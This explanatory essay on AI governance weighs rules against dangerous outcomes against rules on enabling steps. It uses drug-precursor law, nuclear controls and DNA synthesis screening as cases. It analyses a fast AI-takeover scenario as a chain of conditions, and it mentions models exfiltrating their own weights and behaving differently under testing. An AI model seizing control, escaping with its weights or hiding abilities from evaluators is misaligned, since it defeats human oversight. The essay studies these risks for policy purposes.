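# Restricting the Enabling Step or the Dangerous Capability in AI Governance

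## Endpoints, precursors and the hardest step

A government that wants to keep people from reaching a dangerous result can forbid the result or restrict something people need to reach it. Drug law, arms control and laboratory safety contain both kinds of rule. Legislators and researchers now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would forbid systems that humans cannot stop, while others would limit the chips, data or abilities such systems need.

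Cold medicine is an everyday example. Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, but illegal laboratories turn it into methamphetamine. American law already punished people who made or sold methamphetamine when the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, signed in March 2006, added controls on the ingredient. According to the FDA's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*, shops must keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check the buyer's photo identification, record the sale in a logbook, and limit how much one person buys in a day and in a month. The sale of a single package of no more than 60 milligrams doesn't have to be logged.

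The *endpoint* is the dangerous capability or result that a rule exists to prevent. In this example it is methamphetamine, and with pathogens and AI it is something like a usable biological weapon or an AI system that humans cannot stop. A *precursor step* is a material, piece of knowledge, ability or event that someone needs to reach the endpoint but that does no harm by itself, such as obtaining pseudoephedrine. An *endpoint rule* applies when the dangerous capability or result itself is at issue. A *precursor rule* applies to everyone who takes the step, whatever their purpose, so the pharmacist also asks a person with a cold for identification.

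Because such a restriction applies regardless of purpose, it also causes *spillover*, which is the loss to work or ordinary life that was never going to lead to the endpoint. For example, the FDA tells people with chronic sinus trouble that the law will limit how much medicine they can buy.

Precursor rules also give people a reason to look for a *substitute route*, another way to reach the endpoint that avoids the restricted step. In *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bąkowski (2026) describes drug precursors as substances with legitimate commercial or industrial uses that people also use to make illicit drugs, and notes that European law controls them by listing substances one at a time. The European Commission reports that criminal networks have responded with "designer precursors", chemicals that have no known legitimate use outside research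 and innovation. The lists grow in response, and from September 2026 European controls cover nine more substances, according to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026). Substitution can also help legitimate users. Many American manufacturers reformulated their cold remedies without pseudoephedrine, and customers could go on buying those from the open shelf.

Biology has a recent endpoint rule. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility and, through a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules of known life. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide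 Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal oversight worked from a limited list of pathogens. Under the new policy, whether an experiment may go ahead depends on its potential consequences. The words "substantial risk" make the rule apply before any such outcome occurs, because a scientist has to judge what an experiment might produce before applying for the grant. The prohibition mostly doesn't cover purely computational design of biological agents, even though it may be a step toward the same outcomes.

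The endpoint depends partly on how a rule is drafted. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention classes certain chemicals from the last stage of production as chemical weapons in their own right. At that stage no one has used the chemicals in an attack, but they are so close to the finished weapon that the treaty's drafters saw little reason to wait and drew the legal line one step earlier.

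### Four kinds of precursor

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating text. Most models today learn from data through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, called *weights*, to improve its outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An *AI agent* uses tools and acts in its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. A *capability test*, usually called an evaluation, measures how well a system performs tasks under set conditions.

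A chip, a dataset, an ability to act alone and a theft of weights can all be precursors to the same endpoint, but they differ in what a regulator can control, and a rule that suits one may be useless for another. Policy debates often conflate them.

Materials and other physical inputs, such as synthetic DNA, AI chips and pseudoephedrine, are the most familiar kind. Someone makes and sells each item, and it can only be in one place at a time, so a rule can require the seller to check customers, keep records and refuse suspicious orders. In one case, two researchers switched an AI program from drug discovery to predicting toxins. Anderljung and Hazell think that order screening by chemical suppliers and controls on synthesis materials probably matter more than restrictions on the program, because a predicted toxin can't harm anyone until someone makes it.

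Knowledge and data are different because they can be copied at almost no cost. Governments can do little once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, American officials tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Rules for knowledge therefore have to apply before release and govern access. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme for newly created data that could give AI models dangerous biological skills. It sorts pathogen data into five levels, the lowest of which covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. For especially sensitive data, it favours secure computing environments where approved researchers run their code and can take out only checked results.

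The case for treating data as a precursor rests on early experiments in which developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological AI models, and the models then did worse on tasks about viruses. However, Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses. They assume that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour is especially important for dangerous skills, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can generalise that well from less sensitive data, that data can substitute for the more sensitive kind, and the levels would need revision.

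The abilities of an AI system are a third kind of precursor, and they can't be locked away like a physical object. *Autonomous replication* means that a system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. *Long-horizon agency* is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps over hours, days or longer without supervision. Neither is a harm in itself, and long-horizon agency is a large part of what customers pay for. An ability emerges during training, often alongside others that the developer wanted, so a rule needs a capability test and a *capability threshold*, a tested level at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and such frameworks typically tie safeguards to thresholds. But measuring an ability is harder than counting tablets in a shop.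 Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

The remaining kind is an event, and the central example is *weight exfiltration*, the removal of model weights from the developer's control by a thief, an insider or the model itself. An event happens at a particular moment, usually against the developer's wishes, and licences and purchase limits do not apply to it. The useful rules require security beforehand and a fast report afterwards. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, includes unauthorised access to weights and their exfiltration in its definition of a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that such an event counts only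 if it results in death or bodily injury. Large developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. The duty to report this precursor therefore depends on harm. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anybody falls outside that part of the definition, although a warning would be most useful then.

### The hardest step and the best step to restrict

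The *rate-limiting step* is the precursor step that accounts for most of the time or difficulty of reaching the endpoint. It is a natural target for restriction because someone who cannot complete it gains little from finding the other steps easy. A *chokepoint* is a step that nearly every route passes through and that a regulator can see and control. *The Geopolitics of Science and Technology*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific change, similarly describes a choke point as a critical material, process or platform on which a wider system depends. On that account, targeting a choke point is efficient because controlling it affects everything downstream.

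The rate-limiting step, meaning the one that the person attempting the path finds hardest, is not necessarily the chokepoint, because a rule depends on what the regulator can observe and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates the main inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on four properties that affect this control: whether outsiders can detect the thing, whether someone can exclude others from it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers there are.

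| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

None of the four properties measures how hard a step is. A given group's scarcest ingredient might well be a few gifted researchers or one unpublished idea, but both would be poor targets for a rule. Ideas are hard to detect, talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties protect researchers. Computing power scores well on these properties because large data centres are easy to spot and chips can be counted.

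The cold-medicine law also shows that the step a law restricts need not be the hardest one. Buying tablets takes no skill, but Congress could regulate this step in running an illegal drug laboratory because it happened in a shop, in front of a member of staff.

The difficulty of a step still matters, but it can count both for and against restricting that step. A step that is hard for everyone tends to have few suppliers and few substitutes, which is how some chokepoints arise. The machines that print the most advanced chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, as their only maker. But a hard step already keeps most people out without any law, so restricting it may add less protection than policymakers expect. That natural protection can also disappear. In 2025 several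 AI developers released new models with extra safeguards because, Bengio and colleagues report, tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If software can supply the expertise, policies can no longer rely on it being scarce, but checks on orders for physical materials still work.

The hardest step may not be the best target for two further reasons. First, the step that holds back a dangerous project may also hold back medical research, so a rule there would slow both. Second, a violation may happen too quickly to stop. An inspector can interrupt a process that takes months and needs visible deliveries, but someone can copy a file of weights before anybody has read the alert. A step's difficulty only partly determines whether it is a good target, so a regulator also has to ask how many routes pass through it, whether violations are visible early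 enough to stop, and who else uses it.

### The general case for each kind of rule

The economist Steven Shavell treats the choice as one about timing. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), he compares legal intervention before an act, after the act but before any harm, and after the harm. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, a fence may work better than a fine. Putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive, so society relies on penalties instead.

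One strong argument for restricting a step is that punishment after the fact fails when the harm is large and the offender cannot pay for it. In Shavell's example, a person gains 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit. If the law fines only those who cause harm, the fine must reach 500 to deter (0.1 × 500 = 50), and a person who owns less than 500 will go ahead. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm results, deters anyone who owns at least 50. No offender could pay for a pandemic, which strengthens the case for acting early and, where even a certain penalty would not deter, for physical prevention.

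The other strong argument for the early rule is that regulators can see development more easily than use. A copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves or foreign states can run copies out of regulators' sight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rules on the use of AI are not enough on their own to address the most severe risks, and that governments also need to oversee development, most feasibly by tracking computing power.

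The main argument for endpoint rules is that an early rule has to treat people alike before anyone knows what they will do. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from someone paid to defend it. They therefore call early restrictions "often a blunt tool", and would accept them more readily where later measures are not effective enough, the potential harm is large, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Shavell's analysis also supports endpoint rules whenever private parties know more than the state about how dangerous their acts are. It supports early rules when the state knows more, as when officials know that an insecticide is carcinogenic and its users do not.

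The remaining argument for endpoint rules is that they cover every route to the banned result, including routes that did not exist when legislators wrote the rule. A precursor rule covers only the steps its drafters thought of, and the designer precursors of the drug trade show how quickly people with a motive find other steps.

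## When stopping one step stops the whole path

If every route to an endpoint passes through one step, blocking that step completely prevents the endpoint, however easy the step was. Few rules block a step completely. Most make it slower or less likely to succeed, and how much this protects depends on how the steps combine.

Imagine a group with a harmful project. It has to plan the project, obtain supplies and produce the finished result. All the numbers in this model are illustrative. The group has a 0.8 chance of planning successfully, a 0.5 chance of then obtaining the supplies, and a 0.1 chance of making production work once it has them. It needs all three, so its chance of reaching the endpoint is the product:

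0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 percent

A rule that halves the chance of success at any one step, whether planning, obtaining supplies or production, lowers the total chance to 2 percent, even though production is clearly the hardest. A regulator who wants to halve the risk should choose the step where doing so imposes the least burden.

That result assumes that a rule reduces a step's chance of success proportionally. If a rule instead lowered any step's chance by five percentage points, production would be the best target. Lowering production from 0.10 to 0.05 would halve the total chance, while lowering planning from 0.80 to 0.75 would reduce the total only to 3.75 percent. Helping with a step also works differently from restricting it. Making production certain to work would raise the total to 40 percent, whereas making planning certain to work would raise it only to 5 percent. A new tool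 that helps with the hardest step can therefore do far more damage than one that helps with an easy step.

The model describes a single attempt. If a hundred groups made independent attempts, each with a 4 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 98 percent. Halving every group's chance would lower that probability only to about 87 percent, so a partial restriction is weak protection when many groups might try and one success would be a catastrophe.

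Biosecurity researchers use the same kind of chain. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) divides a deliberate biological attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and assigns each a chance of success. It roughly rates forming the intention, making the plan and getting the biological data as easy, but gives creating the physical pathogen and testing it a low chance of success. The paper therefore suggests that AI's effect on the later, physical steps may matter more than its effect on the earlier ones, which fits the arithmetic above. These ratings are notional and rely on expert judgement, because the data needed to estimate the actual probabilities does not exist. The steps also affect one another. For example, a more dangerous strain may be harder to acquire, which lowers the chance of success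 but raises the possible harm.

### Delay

The times for each step add up instead of multiplying, and this changes the result. Suppose planning takes 1 month, obtaining supplies 2 months and production 12 months, for a total of 15 months. A rule that doubles the production time adds 12 months, while one that doubles the planning time adds only 1. A regulator who wants to gain time therefore has a special reason to restrict the rate-limiting step. This reason is even stronger when steps can overlap. If the group could work on all three at once, the project would take 12 months, and doubling the planning time would add nothing.

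A delay helps only if somebody uses it. Police can use an extra year to find the group, and a health ministry can use it to stockpile vaccine. If nobody is looking or preparing, the group reaches the endpoint a year later.

### Substitute routes and better tools

So far the group has had only one way to do each step. Suppose a second, worse production method has a 0.03 chance of working, and a regulator completely blocks the first. The group switches to the second method, and its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.03, or 1.2 percent, so completely blocking the first method for the hardest step has removed 70 percent of the risk.

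The share of risk that remains is the substitute's chance of success divided by the original's (0.03 ÷ 0.1 = 30 percent). The regulator therefore needs to know how good the next-best method is, which can't be inferred from the difficulty of the current one. An imperfect rule on an easier step can reduce risk more than the perfect block on production. If there is no other way to obtain supplies, a rule that cuts the chance of obtaining them from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves a total risk of 0.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent after the block on production.

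New technology can change the chances after the rule is in force. If an AI system raises the chance of successful production from 10 to 50 percent, the whole project's chance of success rises from 4 to 20 percent. Production is then as likely to succeed as obtaining supplies, and any further improvement would make supplies the bottleneck. Halving the chance of obtaining supplies would bring the total down to 10 percent, still more than twice the original risk. To get back to 4 percent, the regulator would have to cut the chance of success at one of the steps by a factor of five.

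AI might also improve the substitute method. If the method's chance of success rose from 0.03 to 0.08, the total chance under the perfect block would rise from 1.2 to 3.2 percent, and most of the rule's benefit would disappear even if everyone complied.

### Control is usually shared

Biochemists have argued over the phrase "rate-limiting step," which comes from chemistry. A living cell makes many substances through a chain of reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme, and researchers used to look for the one enzyme that set the pace. Henrik Kacser and James Burns's *The Control of Flux* (1973) instead measured each enzyme's influence by its *control coefficient*, the percentage change in the rate of the whole pathway when the enzyme's activity changes by 1 percent. The paper showed that the coefficients of all the enzymes in a pathway sum to one.

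If every enzyme works 1 percent faster, the whole pathway runs 1 percent faster, so the enzymes' individual contributions must add up to 1 percent. In principle, one enzyme could account for the whole increase, with a coefficient of one and the others at zero. It would then be rate-limiting in the strict sense, but usually several enzymes share control.

The same method applies to the delay example. If production goes 1 percent faster, the group saves about 0.12 months out of 15, or 0.8 percent of the total. Each step's coefficient is its share of the total time. The table gives these shares for the original project and for a version in which software has cut production from twelve months to one.

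| Step | Months at first | Share of control | Months with faster production | Share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Obtaining supplies | 2 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Production | 12 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |

At first, production has most of the control, but after the software arrives, no step has more than half. A rule that doubles the production time used to add a year and now adds a month, so a regulator who targeted production based on the old figures would protect very little.

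The sum-to-one result applies to speeds, not to chances of success. A 1 percent change in any of the three chances changes their product by about 1 percent, so each coefficient is one and their sum is three. Finding the bottleneck is therefore a good way to slow a project down, but not a reliable way to make it fail.

### Fast AI takeover as a chain of conditions

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, applies this kind of reasoning to a much-debated scenario. In a *fast takeoff*, an AI system becomes far more capable than people and gains decisive power before anyone can respond. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the scenario into six conditions, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

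1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It misuses that ability quickly.

Luuk claims that these conditions are together sufficient for a fast catastrophe. They are not necessary, because a catastrophe could also happen by accident or over a longer period, so removing one condition blocks only this path. A system can meet the knowledge condition either by learning quickly or by knowing enough from the start, and a rule against fast learning achieves nothing in the second case. The control condition has no such alternative, which makes control a better target than learning.

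But the chain fails without superintelligence just as it fails without control, so the six conditions alone give no reason to prefer one over the other. Luuk's preference comes from a second model, in which a system's competence is IKC + KC + C. *I* is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, given fixed knowledge and computing power. *K* is the knowledge the system can reach without new experiments or new permissions. *C* is control, the set of actions it can carry out with its present tools, access and authority. Each has a score between 0 and 1.

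With all three scores at 1, competence is 3. Halving intelligence lowers it to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2, and halving control to 1.5. Control has the largest effect because Luuk chose to multiply every term by it. The idea behind that choice is reasonable, since a system that cannot act or communicate has almost no effect on the world. But Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and not a calibrated law. It can organise the argument, but it isn't evidence for the conclusion. It also treats the three scores as separate, while much of the worry about superintelligence is that a clever enough system would use persuasion or hacking to gain control that nobody gave it.

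Luuk also ran a simulation in which an agent looks for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Some discoveries become testable only after others have been made. The agent's intelligence, written β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis rather than a random one. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent is. In some versions, ten discoveries that lead to many others also need authorisation, which multiplies their test time by 20 in the digital setting and by 5 in the physical one. The table shows the average time, over 100 runs, that the agent took to make all the gains it could.

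| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

The advantage never exceeds nine. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses is useful, the chance that an agent with score β runs a useful test is β + (1 − β)*r*. When nearly all hypotheses are useless, *r* is close to zero and the ratio between the two agents approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. When all of them are useful, both agents do equally well. The ceiling is a ratio of two scores that the modeller chose, although Luuk treats it as a limit on what intelligence can add. Nobody has measured β for people or for AI systems, and with a weaker agent at 0.0009, which Luuk also tried, the ceiling is 1,000.

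A more robust result is that intelligence shortens the search but not the experiments, as in the delay model. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. The simulation holds the test time fixed, however, so it leaves out the possibility that a clever system invents faster instruments.

Luuk concludes that authorisation steps constrain superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is right in relative terms, since the digital authorisations made the superintelligent agent take almost five times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent lost more time, 56 units compared with 41, and the superintelligent agent with authorisation steps still finished well before the ordinary agent without them.

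The figures also show a larger effect from limiting intelligence, the policy that Luuk argues against. In the digital setting, the superintelligent agent lost 41 units to authorisation steps and would have lost 80 if its intelligence had been lowered to the ordinary level. In the physical setting, the losses were 867 and 7,774. The sizes of these interventions are arbitrary, so the simulation can't show whether limiting intelligence is better or worse than requiring authorisation.

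Luuk accepts that lower intelligence delays progress in every scenario but rejects limiting it on practical grounds. Developers want capable systems, and if one developer holds back, another's system may become superintelligent anyway. Luuk also argues that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time during a fast takeoff, while a slow takeoff would leave time for limits on control and knowledge to work as well. But a government could limit intelligence before training, and Luuk's own safeguards would have to be in place in advance too. Commercial pressure also works against those safeguards because, as Luuk acknowledges, customers want AI agents with broad access and few approval steps.

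The case for restricting control is strongest where a dangerous action has to pass through something slow and physical, such as a laboratory or a key that two people have to turn. It is weakest for purely digital actions such as financial transfers, for which Luuk recommends adding mandatory delays, approval by several people and hardware that software cannot override. Whether this works depends on how well these barriers hold, but in the simulation an agent can never get around an authorisation step. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting control is futile and the only remaining option is to build systems that don't want to misuse their abilities. Luuk replies that the superintelligence would have to find the flaw, gain the means to exploit it and act before defenders responded, and that how hard this is depends on the particular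 system.

### Nuclear materials

Soon after the Second World War, governments had to choose between restricting nuclear weapons and restricting the steps toward making them. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

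The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious proposal they had started from, an endpoint rule under which nations would outlaw atomic bombs and let inspectors check that nobody was making any. Peaceful and military atomic work were, for much of their course, "interchangeable and interdependent", so a country could build most of what it needed for a bomb while keeping its promise. Inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. A single large uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors to watch people as well as instruments, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job.

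*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international agency that would own and run the dangerous steps itself, including mining and refining uranium, enriching it, operating the reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The report explains that opening a uranium mine would then be a violation in itself and a "red light" for everyone else, whatever the country said the mine was for. Noticing a prohibited activity is much easier than working out whether a permitted one has a hidden purpose.

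Uranium suited this plan because it was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so every route to a bomb needed it. Barnard and colleagues still wanted some control at every stage from raw material to weapon, because they thought outside control at any single point would not be reliable enough. They also tried to limit the effect on safer work, so nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and operate power reactors whose fuel had been made hard to use in weapons. A country that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it, which would give others time to react. Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous work to shift as technology changed, and wanted the agency to do its own research so that it would notice these shifts.

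The plan failed politically when the Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations in 1946. Today's system is closer to the one the consultants had dismissed, in which countries own nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, verify their accounts of nuclear material.

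This has gone better than the consultants predicted. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more have the industry to build them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to control of materials, because alliances and security guarantees also gave countries reasons not to build a bomb. But accounting for material has produced some warnings. In 1992, for example, inspectors found that North Korea's declaration about its plutonium did not match their samples.

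The treaty's main weakness, the one that worried the consultants, is that a country can legally complete the hardest steps and come close to a bomb before it breaks any rule. The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and it does not forbid its members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium under inspection. Iran built enrichment plants as a member of the treaty and defended them by citing this right. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, which never joined, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Inspectors could also miss what a country did not declare, such as Iraq's secret programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later obtained wider powers of access.

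### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

The methamphetamine trade offers a better test than nuclear history, which has few clean ones because so much else changed at the same time. Illegal laboratories made the drug from pseudoephedrine or the related ingredient ephedrine, both of which take a complex industrial process to produce. According to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises reporting by *The Oregonian*, only nine factories in the world produced them. This gave methamphetamine a more obvious chokepoint in its supply chain than most drugs have had.

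In mid-1995 the American government disrupted that supply by acting against the ingredients' suppliers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the drug market, public health and crime in California before and after the disruption. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 percent, and use of the drug among people who had been arrested by 55 percent. The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

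The market then recovered. The price returned to its original level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests approached their earlier levels within eighteen months. An abstract from the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs describes how traffickers adjusted to such federal efforts by turning to substitute ingredients and other distributors at home and abroad.

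The disruption was so large and abrupt that something else is unlikely to explain the whole change. A before-and-after comparison is less reliable for judging how long the effects lasted, since other things in the drug market may have changed in the meantime. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) had earlier compared several national indicators, with mixed results. Emergency-room mentions of methamphetamine fell by 31 percent after the 1995 action, and the share of male arrestees in San Diego who tested positive fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. But a national price series showed no increase in 1995. A short price spike in California could partly disappear in national quarterly figures, but a tripling would be unlikely to disappear completely.

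Reuter and Caulkins also warn against judging such a rule by its peak effect. The better measure is the total harm avoided until the market recovers. For example, if hospital admissions fall by half and return to normal at a steady rate over eighteen months, the rule prevents about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a real gain, but drug sellers adapt, while the burden on regulators, manufacturers and patients may continue for years.

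Later retail controls did less to reduce the supply of methamphetamine. Thirty-five American states restricted the sale of cold medicines between 2004 and 2006. Because they did so at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, which was valuable in itself because the laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste. However, the researchers found no rise in the drug's purity-adjusted price and no change in the results of drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users seem to have switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

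When Mexico restricted the same ingredients, its methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and 2008, and production in the United States increased, according to the Department of Justice. Federal figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* show that between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram in the United States fell from $152 to $66, while purity rose from 56 to 92 percent. By 2015 the controls had changed where and how people made the drug, but they hadn't kept it scarce.

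### Conditions for a good precursor rule

A precursor rule works best on a step that is necessary, visible, controllable, hard to replace and rarely used for beneficial purposes. Few steps meet all five conditions, and those that do can later stop meeting them.

Whether a step is necessary depends partly on current technology. Every route to a nuclear bomb needed uranium in 1946 and still does, but methamphetamine producers needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine only until they had another method. Falling compute needs could similarly make limits on AI chips less effective.

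The step also has to be visible early enough for others to act, as the diversion of reactor fuel would have been. Banning the step itself for everyone outside a small licensed group helps, because inspectors then don't have to prove intent.

The illustrative project with a 4 percent chance of success can be used to compare controllability and substitution. If a ban on the main production method stops nine groups in ten from using it, the tenth keeps its 4 percent chance and the others fall back on the substitute method at 1.2 percent, so the average is about 1.5 percent. Perfect enforcement would lower the average to 1.2 percent, while removing the substitute at the current level of enforcement would lower it to 0.4 percent. Once a rule is reasonably well enforced, a regulator may therefore gain more by finding and closing other routes than by enforcing the rule more strictly. Both tasks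 are easier when a few firms supply everyone, which is also part of the appeal of screening orders at the companies that make synthetic DNA.

The loss of beneficial uses is usually counted as a drawback of restricting a step, but those uses can also make the restriction less protective. People who need the step for good reasons will ask for exemptions, and a government that wants their support will often grant them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty won nearly universal membership partly by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology, and that promise left countries a legal way to take the steps that the consultants of 1946 had wanted to close off.

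## Gene synthesis screening as a control point

DNA stores genetic information as a string of chemical units called nucleotides, and companies now make it to order. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a typical purchase, in which a scientist who wants to study a protein that might help treat a rare neurological disorder sends a request to a synthesis company, which ships back a vial of genetic material within days. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus would probably have to buy DNA too. Many biosecurity specialists therefore want a check at this point, which Christine Wormuth, head of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes as "where digital ideas become physical reality".

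A gene synthesis order is a control point because a company has to read it. Before the purchase, a project to build a pathogen consists of files and advice, which are hard to control. Most viral genomes are already public, and Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3 percent of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. After the purchase, the work moves into a laboratory where perhaps nobody is watching.

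The fullest case for screening DNA orders is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they are advocates as well as analysts. They and their research partners compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. A DNA order also identifies both the customer and the sequence they want, whereas an order for pipettes doesn't show what they will be used for. And gene-length DNA is difficult to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union.

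### From order to delivery

When an order arrives, software compares it with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the order for further review. The company also confirms the customer's identity, looks at their institution and assesses whether the stated research purpose is plausible. It then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and may report the customer to the authorities.

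A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a flag doesn't mean that the customer intends harm. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes screening as a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe. Current tools only approximate this, because they look for resemblance to known threats. They flag some harmless sequences only because they come from a regulated organism, and they can miss a hazard that doesn't resemble anything in the database. Companies also use different databases. IFP notes that no government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard by June 2026, although an industry consortium had sorted more than 1.1 million sequences to prepare one.

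### Voluntary practice and law

For two decades screening was mostly voluntary. Scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and a few years later private developers wrote screening software that companies could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Leading suppliers joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily. Other companies have little commercial reason to follow. No bioweapon is known to have been made from synthetic DNA, so screening costs a supplier money with no obvious return, and a competitor that skips the checks can charge less.

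The US government has used its research funding to promote screening. A 2024 framework required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it relied on the companies' own statements that they did. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up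 to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

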